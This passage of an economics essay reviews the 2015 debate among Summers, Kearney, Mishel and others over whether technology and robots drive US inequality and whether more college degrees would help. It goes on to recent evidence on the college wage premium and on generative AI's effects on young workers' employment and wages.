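Konczal's report of the forum suggested that Summers had dismissed technology's role altogether. Two weeks later, Jim Tankersley asked Summers to clarify in *Robots are hurting middle class workers and education won't solve the problem* (The Washington Post, 2015). Summers said that technology had probably been an important cause of inequality, though not the only one or necessarily the dominant one. Summers added that a wave of innovation that replaced labor seemed to be under way, and that the country was probably "only in the early innings". As an example, Summers recalled that a university economics department once had one assistant for every two professors, and now had a couple of assistants for a couple of dozen professors.

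Summers also tied the rise of the top 1 percent to technology. He argued that George Eastman's cameras made him rich and supported thousands of middle-class workers in Rochester, New York, while Steve Jobs's ideas made fortunes without supporting a comparable middle class. Mishel and Bivens disagreed and attributed the rise to finance and executive pay.

Konczal answered in the Roosevelt Institute's *What are the Robots Doing?* (2015) by separating three claims that people make about robots:

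- Technology has played an important role in 35 years of stagnant wages, rising inequality and falling participation.
- Technology, or a shortage of technical skills, explains the weak recovery from the recession.
- Robots are about to replace human labor in massive numbers.

Konczal said that Summers and Autor had demolished the claim about the recovery, and agreed with Summers that technology belonged in the longer story. This was a retreat from the original post, which said the two had torn apart the much broader idea that a "Machine Age is responsible for our economic plight". Kearney and her co-authors were making a cautious version of the 35-year claim, so the supposed refutation mostly did not apply to their paper.

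Konczal thought economists had nonetheless changed their minds about how much each cause contributed to inequality. Almost ten years earlier, the Harvard economist Greg Mankiw had described a consensus that policy was not a main cause of its rise. By 2015, Summers was listing weak labor markets and excess profits as causes alongside technology. But in a 2017 Axios interview, *Summers*, he shifted his emphasis toward technology, calling its reduction of the demand for labor "one of the defining trends" of the previous 40 years. He did not explain how this fit with the productivity figures, which had hardly improved.

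### The men who were not working

The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job. Kearney and her co-authors barely discuss this group. They cite the poll of people without work, and they mention participation only to say that it rose during the twentieth century as farm jobs disappeared. Summers made this group central to the forum's discussion by pointing out that the share of prime-age men without jobs had risen from about 6 percent in the 1960s to 16 percent.

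Something went wrong, but Summers was careful to say that the cause can't be determined from these numbers. He mentioned technology, globalization, political power and policies that promote dependence as possibilities. The United States did worse on this measure in 2017 than most of Western Europe, where employers could buy the same machines, which suggests that technology was not the only cause. Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, pointed to the growth of the prison population, since many employers avoid hiring people with criminal records.

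Acemoglu and Restrepo produced the best-known estimate of how many jobs were lost to robots. In *Robots and Jobs* (2017), they compared local labor markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. Employment and wages did worse in areas with more workers in industries that were adopting industrial robots. Cheaper goods from a factory that uses robots can create jobs elsewhere, so they used a model of trade between areas to calculate the national effect. They estimated a loss of 360,000 to 670,000 jobs over the 17 years.

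Mishel and Bivens accept the local estimates of robots' effect on jobs as high-quality but distrust the national ones, partly because the model assumes full employment in both 1990 and 2007. Even the upper estimate is only about 40,000 jobs a year. It corresponds to a fall of 0.34 percentage points in the share of people with jobs, while the employed share of prime-age Americans fell 4.1 points between 2000 and 2016. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but robots' effect would have to be far larger to explain most of that fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that Chinese imports had about three times the effect of robots, and found that other investment in information technology had a neutral or positive effect on employment.

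This evidence supports Mishel on the size of the effect, at least up to 2007. But robots did reduce employment in the places that used them most, so the evidence does not support the claim in the subtitle of Mishel and Bivens's report that there is no evidence of automation leading to joblessness.

Kearney returned to the subject in a 2020 study with the economist Katharine Abraham. Deming and his co-authors cite it in saying that automation of blue-collar production hit less educated men especially hard. That could also partly explain why men's pay stagnated while women's rose.

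The newest employment figures are ambiguous. In November 2026 unemployment was 4.0 percent and 59.3 percent of adults had a job, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The second figure includes retirees, so it falls as the population ages and is a poor guide to employment among prime-age men. Low unemployment is hard to reconcile with mass displacement by machines. But Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell that month because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Summers had warned about this kind of loss, which the unemployment rate does not capture.

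### Demand, bargaining power and the politics of blame

Summers's first remedy was more demand. If government spending and low interest rates keep demand strong, firms have to compete for workers, who can then ask for higher pay. Some evidence supports this. The employed share of prime-age Americans fell 5.4 percentage points in the Great Recession and had regained 3.5 by 2016 as the economy recovered. But Summers had also told the forum that the share of men without work would not be very different at full employment, which implies that more demand would not be enough. Low unemployment also doesn't guarantee higher real pay. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose 3 percent in the year to November 2026, while prices rose 3.7 percent.

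The other remedies concerned who gets the profits. Summers noticed that profits were at a record high while interest rates, after inflation, were at a record low. If companies were earning so much because capital was scarce, lenders should have been earning a lot too. Summers inferred that much of the profit was "rent", income from a protected position rather than from investing. Stronger unions, a higher minimum wage and profit sharing would give workers more of this rent. Shorter patents and looser zoning rules would reduce it, and more progressive taxes would redistribute what remained.

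Summers thought the usual proposals were far too small. If income had still been distributed as it was in 1979, the bottom 80 percent of Americans would have had $1 trillion a year more, or about $11,000 per family. He guessed that the earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of low-wage workers, cost about $50 billion. Even increasing it by half would make up only 2.5 percent of the $1 trillion.

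Rubin had raised some of the same ideas in his opening remarks. He suggested extending the tax credit to people further up the income scale, making collective bargaining easier, and perhaps redistributing more. None of these proposals is in the paper, although it does cite weaker unions as a cause of the problem.

That omission mattered because Democrats were choosing an economic program for 2016. Mishel called the Project's backers "Wall Street Democrats" and said they put Hillary Clinton in a bind. Rubin was a longtime Clinton adviser, but so were the leaders of the Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning policy group. In January 2015 that group had published a report by a commission Summers co-chaired, which called for full employment, stronger bargaining rights and higher labor standards. DeLong guessed, in a piece published by Equitable Growth, that the quarrel was partly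 about who would staff a Democratic administration in 2017. Even DeLong, who came from Rubin's wing of the party, thought Mishel "largely right". Rubin and Summers had also moved some way toward Mishel, so the two sides were closer on policy than their insults made them seem.

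## Would more education help? The proposal, the objection and the simulation

Education gets more space in the paper than any other remedy. Kearney and colleagues take their reasoning from Goldin and Katz's book *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). Goldin and Katz argue that graduates' pay advantage widens when skill-biased technical change raises demand for them faster than schools and colleges raise the supply, and shrinks when supply grows faster.

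Americans born in 1930 had about eleven years of schooling by age 30, and those born in 1950 had about thirteen, a gain of roughly one year per decade. The pace slowed sharply for people born after about 1950. They began turning 30 around 1980, just before the college wage premium started its long rise, so the timing fits Goldin and Katz's account well.

Kearney and colleagues conclude that more Americans need more education, and that it should better match what employers need. They want schools to improve at teaching math, science, persuasive writing and teamwork. They want colleges to enroll more students from poor families and offer some training for particular industries, along with general skills that let people change jobs later. They also want older workers to have chances to keep learning. They don't specify a program, cost or target for these proposals or the others in the paper.

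"The Future of Work in the Age of the Machine" also warns that demand might shift faster than workers can respond, "threatening even those with advanced levels of education". The paper gives this problem only one sentence, but it matters more to the argument than that suggests. A bachelor's degree takes about four years, and by graduation employers may no longer want the work a student trained for.

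### Summers's "evasion" and Mishel's flat wages

Summers made two arguments against relying on education. At the forum, he said that training some people without raising the demand for labor helps them "win a race to get a finite number of jobs". If 100 people want work and there are 90 jobs, training the ten without jobs may get them hired, but ten other people will then be out of work. He called the idea that training would let people fill jobs already waiting for them "fundamentally an evasion". His evidence was that wages were rising by only 2 percent a year and that their growth had not sped up in five years. If employers were short of skilled workers, pay should have been soaring somewhere, but he saw no sign of that in even 3 percent of the economy.

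This argument is strong in a slump but weaker over decades, because the number of jobs is not fixed in the long run. Summers's other argument does not depend on a slump. He told The Washington Post that education was "an immensely worthwhile investment" but would not do much about inequality, for these reasons:

- Almost two-thirds of the 2030 labor force had already left school.
- Most inequality is among people with the same level of education, and it is somewhat greater among college graduates than among high school graduates.
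- Better schooling has little to do with the rising share of the top 1 percent.

Mishel doubted that degrees were still paying off. He wrote in The American Prospect that wages had been flat since 2000 for the bottom 70 percent of college graduates, and that their advantage over other workers had barely grown since the mid-1990s. Young graduates were increasingly taking jobs that didn't require a degree, and many were working as unpaid interns. This is good evidence against a growing shortage of graduates. But a degree could still be a good investment, because its value to a student depends on the gap between what graduates earn and what they would earn without a degree, and that gap was still large.

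### One in ten men gets a degree

On March 31, 2015, Hershbein, Kearney and Summers published the simulation in a short essay called *Increasing Education* to show that Summers's remark and the paper's recommendation were compatible. They took survey data on the 2013 earnings of American men aged 25 to 64, including men who had not worked, and supposed that one in ten of those without a bachelor's degree instantly got one. This raised the share of graduates from 31.8 to 38.9 percent, almost as large an increase as the country had achieved in the previous 34 years. They assigned each new graduate the earnings of a randomly chosen existing graduate.

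They then adjusted everyone's pay, since more graduates should mean lower pay for graduates and higher pay for everyone else. From earlier research they assumed that a 10 percent rise in the relative supply of graduates lowers their relative wage by 6 percent, an elasticity of 0.6. Relative supply here means the number of graduates divided by the number of non-graduates:

- Before: 0.318 / 0.682 = 0.466
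- After: 0.389 / 0.611 = 0.637
- Increase: 0.637 / 0.466 = 1.365, or about 37 percent

The essay rounds this to "more than 30 percent" and multiplies by 0.6 to get a fall of 18 percent in graduates' relative wage. Economists estimate this elasticity in logarithms, so simple multiplication is accurate only for small changes. Multiplying the full 37 percent by 0.6 would give a fall of 22 percent, while the exact calculation, 1.365 to the power of −0.6, gives 0.83, a fall of 17 percent. So the essay understates the rise in supply but gets the wage effect about right. It then splits the 18 percent evenly, cutting graduates' pay by 9 percent and raising everyone else's by 9 percent.

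| Men aged 25–64 (2013 dollars) | 1979 | 2013 | 2013 with more graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | $14,324 | $6,100 | $8,720 |
| Median | $37,838 | $34,000 | $37,060 |
| 75th percentile | $56,757 | $62,000 | $65,520 |
| 90th percentile | $75,676 | $100,000 | $101,920 |
| Median ÷ 25th percentile | 2.64 | 5.57 | 4.25 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

In the simulation, earnings at the 25th percentile, where a quarter of men earn less, rise by 43 percent. Median earnings rise by 9 percent, which reverses about four-fifths of their fall since 1979. But the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone earns the same to 1 when one person earns everything, barely changes. This is because more degrees do little to reduce the earnings of men at the top, and graduates' earnings vary more than other men's.

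The gain at the 25th percentile is large partly because about 22 percent of the men had no job at any point in 2013. The 25th percentile is therefore just above the men with no earnings, and a small rise in employment raises it a lot. The essay's figures imply that about 86 percent of graduates worked during the year, compared with 74 percent of other men. The simulation gives new graduates the earnings of existing ones, so some jobless men move into work. Nobody else loses a job in the simulation, so it leaves out the reshuffling that Summers had described at the forum six weeks earlier.

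### The critics and the reply

John Schmitt, who had co-written "Don't Blame the Robots", and Marshall Steinbaum criticized the simulation in May 2015 in *Would graduating more college students reduce wage inequality*, published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. They agreed that more degrees would hardly change overall inequality, but thought the simulation exaggerated the gains at the bottom.

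Steinbaum and Schmitt objected that new graduates would not earn as much as existing ones. They argued that many would compete for the same jobs as before, now with the advantage of a degree, and would push some non-graduates out of work. They cited a 2015 study by Alan Benson, Frank Levy and Raimundo Esteva that found only modest benefits from college for people on the verge of finishing or dropping out. They also objected to the 9 percent raise for men without degrees, because the elasticity behind it came mainly from the 1970s, and in 2015 there were so many underemployed graduates that employers would not need to bid up anyone else's pay.

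The Hamilton Project's *What increasing education will and will not do for earnings* (June 2015) replied that there was "no disagreement" about new graduates' earnings, because the simulation was deliberately designed to give education its best chance of reducing inequality. It defended the wage adjustment on the grounds that dozens of studies supported it and that education policy should not assume a permanent slump.

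I think a footnote in the simulation essay concedes the more important objection. With the wage adjustment, the ratio of median to 25th-percentile earnings falls from 5.57 to 4.25. Without it, the ratio still falls to 4.37, so about nine-tenths of the drop comes from the earnings assigned to new graduates. The footnote also gives an unadjusted ratio of 11.69 between the 90th and 25th percentiles, identical to the adjusted figure, probably because of a copying error.

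The simulation uses assumptions favorable to education, and the Gini coefficient still barely changes. This supports the conclusion that more degrees would not fix overall inequality. But the simulation is poor evidence that they would help the bottom half, because those gains result from the favorable assumptions.

Lazerson and Pfleger (2015), in *Review of Increasing Education*, complain instead that the essay calls raising skills "almost surely the most effective and direct way" to reduce poverty and improve economic security in the long run without comparing it with anything else. They point out that tax credits and Social Security reduce poverty immediately, while education can take decades. The simulation also leaves out tuition and the wages students give up while studying. These criticisms are right, although a government can pay for both tax credits and degrees.

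### The 2020 version

*College Attainment, Income Inequality, and Economic Security* (Hershbein, Kearney and Pardue, 2020) repeated the simulation with 2018 earnings and added women and two-year associate degrees. In its most ambitious scenario, the share of full-time workers aged 25 to 54 with at least a bachelor's degree rises from 45 to 60 percent, and the share with an associate degree rises from 11 to 20 percent. Counting everyone in that age range, this would require 21 million more people with bachelor's degrees.

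Hershbein and colleagues assigned earnings to new graduates in two ways. The first was the random draw from existing graduates, now matched by age, race and sex. To address the problem Steinbaum and Schmitt had raised, the second gave new graduates a fixed percentage raise based on students who barely got into college. The economist Seth Zimmerman had found that students just above the admissions cutoff at a less selective state university later earned 22 percent more than those just below it. Only about a quarter of those admitted because of the cutoff graduated, so the gain per graduate had to be much larger. After allowing for the benefit of attending without finishing, the researchers settled on a 68 percent raise for a bachelor's degree.

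They also estimated a wage response of 0.25 from data since 1979, less than half the 0.6 they had used in 2015. At 0.25, the original simulation would have shown non-graduates' pay rising by about 4 percent instead of 9. Steinbaum and Schmitt were right that 9 percent was too high, though perhaps not for the reason they gave.

The main measure is the 90/10 ratio, the earnings of a full-time worker at the 90th percentile divided by those of one at the 10th. It rose from 4.63 in 1979 to 5.45 in 2018. The table shows what the ratio would be under the ambitious scenario and how much of the rise that would reverse.

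| Wage response estimated from | Random draw | Fixed raise |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–2018 (main result) | 5.16 (35% reversed) | 5.00 (55% reversed) |
| 1963–2018 (appendix) | 4.85 (73% reversed) | 4.64 (99% reversed) |

According to the text of the working paper, the main result reverses "more than half to all" of the increase, but that describes the appendix figures. The main figures show a reversal of about a third to a little over half. In the abstract of the version published in AEA Papers and Proceedings, Hershbein and colleagues say only that more degrees would "shrink gaps" between the 90th percentile and lower ones, which either set of figures supports.

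The fixed raise does at least as well as the random draw for full-time workers, so the gains there do not depend on treating every new graduate like an existing one. It does less than the random draw for all men aged 25 to 54, the group closest to the 2015 simulation. Their ratio of median to 25th-percentile earnings rose from 1.71 in 1979 to 2.18 in 2018. The random draw lowers it to 1.88, but the fixed raise lowers it only to 2.08, because a percentage raise leaves men with no earnings at zero. The poverty rate falls from 11.3 percent to 8.9 percent with the random draw and to 10.1 percent with the fixed raise. How much a degree would help the poorest therefore depends largely on whether having one gets them into work, which neither version tests.

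### The college wage premium since 2000

Mishel was right that the college wage premium had stalled. Graduates earned 39 percent more than workers with only a high school degree in 1980 and 79 percent more in 2000, but the gap was slightly smaller in 2023 than in 2000, according to McKay's *What happened to the college wage premium* (2025). The Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025), which compares graduates with everyone else, shows the premium falling from over 100 percent around 2000 to about 90 percent.

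Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, attribute the premium's stall mainly to a slowdown in skill-biased technological change. Graduates' share of the labor force kept rising, from 31 percent in 2000 to 45 percent in early 2025, but McKay reports that this put about as much downward pressure on the premium in the 2010s as in the 1980s. The difference was that technology no longer raised demand for graduates faster than their supply grew. Kearney and colleagues wrote in 2015 that technology's advance had "accelerated". That may be true of computers, but the demand for graduates does not seem to have sped up.

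Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) offer an explanation in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*. New technologies depend on highly skilled workers at first, but less as they age. A burst of new technology that began in the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s would therefore raise the skill premium and later let it fall. In their model, the decline starts in the 2010s.

If demand no longer favors graduates, increasing their number should narrow the wage gap, though probably slowly. The Cleveland Fed prefers a wage response of about 0.2, close to the 2020 estimate, and projects a college wage premium of 76 percent by 2042 if recent trends continue. A degree would still be worth a lot, although tuition, room and board cost 40 percent more in 2022–23 than in 2000–01.

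The college wage premium has fallen faster since 2022. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín put it at 0.626 in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). If these are differences in logarithms, as is usual, graduates' wage advantage fell from about 87 percent to 78 percent. Wages grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI, where graduates are concentrated, and this accounts for about 28 percent of the drop. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín say this does not prove that AI caused it, and most of the drop has some other explanation.

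### Young workers and AI

The best-known evidence on young workers comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026); Brynjolfsson was one of the forum's main speakers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Employers were hiring fewer young people into these jobs, and there was no comparable gap for experienced workers.

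The authors call these facts descriptive, and there are good reasons for caution. Employment of young workers grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the difference falls to 9 points after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI may be hurting graduate jobs in general, or AI may be hurting them because they are graduate jobs. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before generative AI, particularly during the pandemic. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes this objection.

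Other research finds smaller or different effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves see no widespread job losses, and they cite Chandar, Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and Gimbel and colleagues as finding none in exposed occupations. They also find that employers adjusted through hiring, with little change in base pay. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) instead finds wages 4.9 percent lower in highly exposed jobs than in barely exposed ones, and no detectable change in employment. The two teams use different data, and it is unclear whose findings are more accurate.

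It is also unclear whether a degree makes young workers more or less vulnerable. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports that the decline in exposed jobs falls on young workers without degrees, many of them in office support, but that unemployment also rose by about half a percentage point among graduates in these occupations. Hershbein, in the Upjohn Institute's *New Hires Quality Index reaches a new record high*, finds that more education still leads to better-paid occupations. But according to Fox Business' *Recent college grads are losing their edge in the job market*, the unemployment gap between young college graduates and young high school graduates was recently the narrowest since the late 1970s. The gap had been shrinking since 2008, so AI cannot be the whole explanation.

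Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that rely on knowledge picked up through practice. This is the most awkward finding for the 2015 proposals, because colleges teach the first kind of knowledge. If AI is the cause, more classroom instruction would help less than a way into a first job. That first job matters a great deal for graduates because most of their advantage comes later. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) cites research in which the college premium grows from 27 percent at age 25 to 60 percent at age 55, as graduates move into professions that reward experience.
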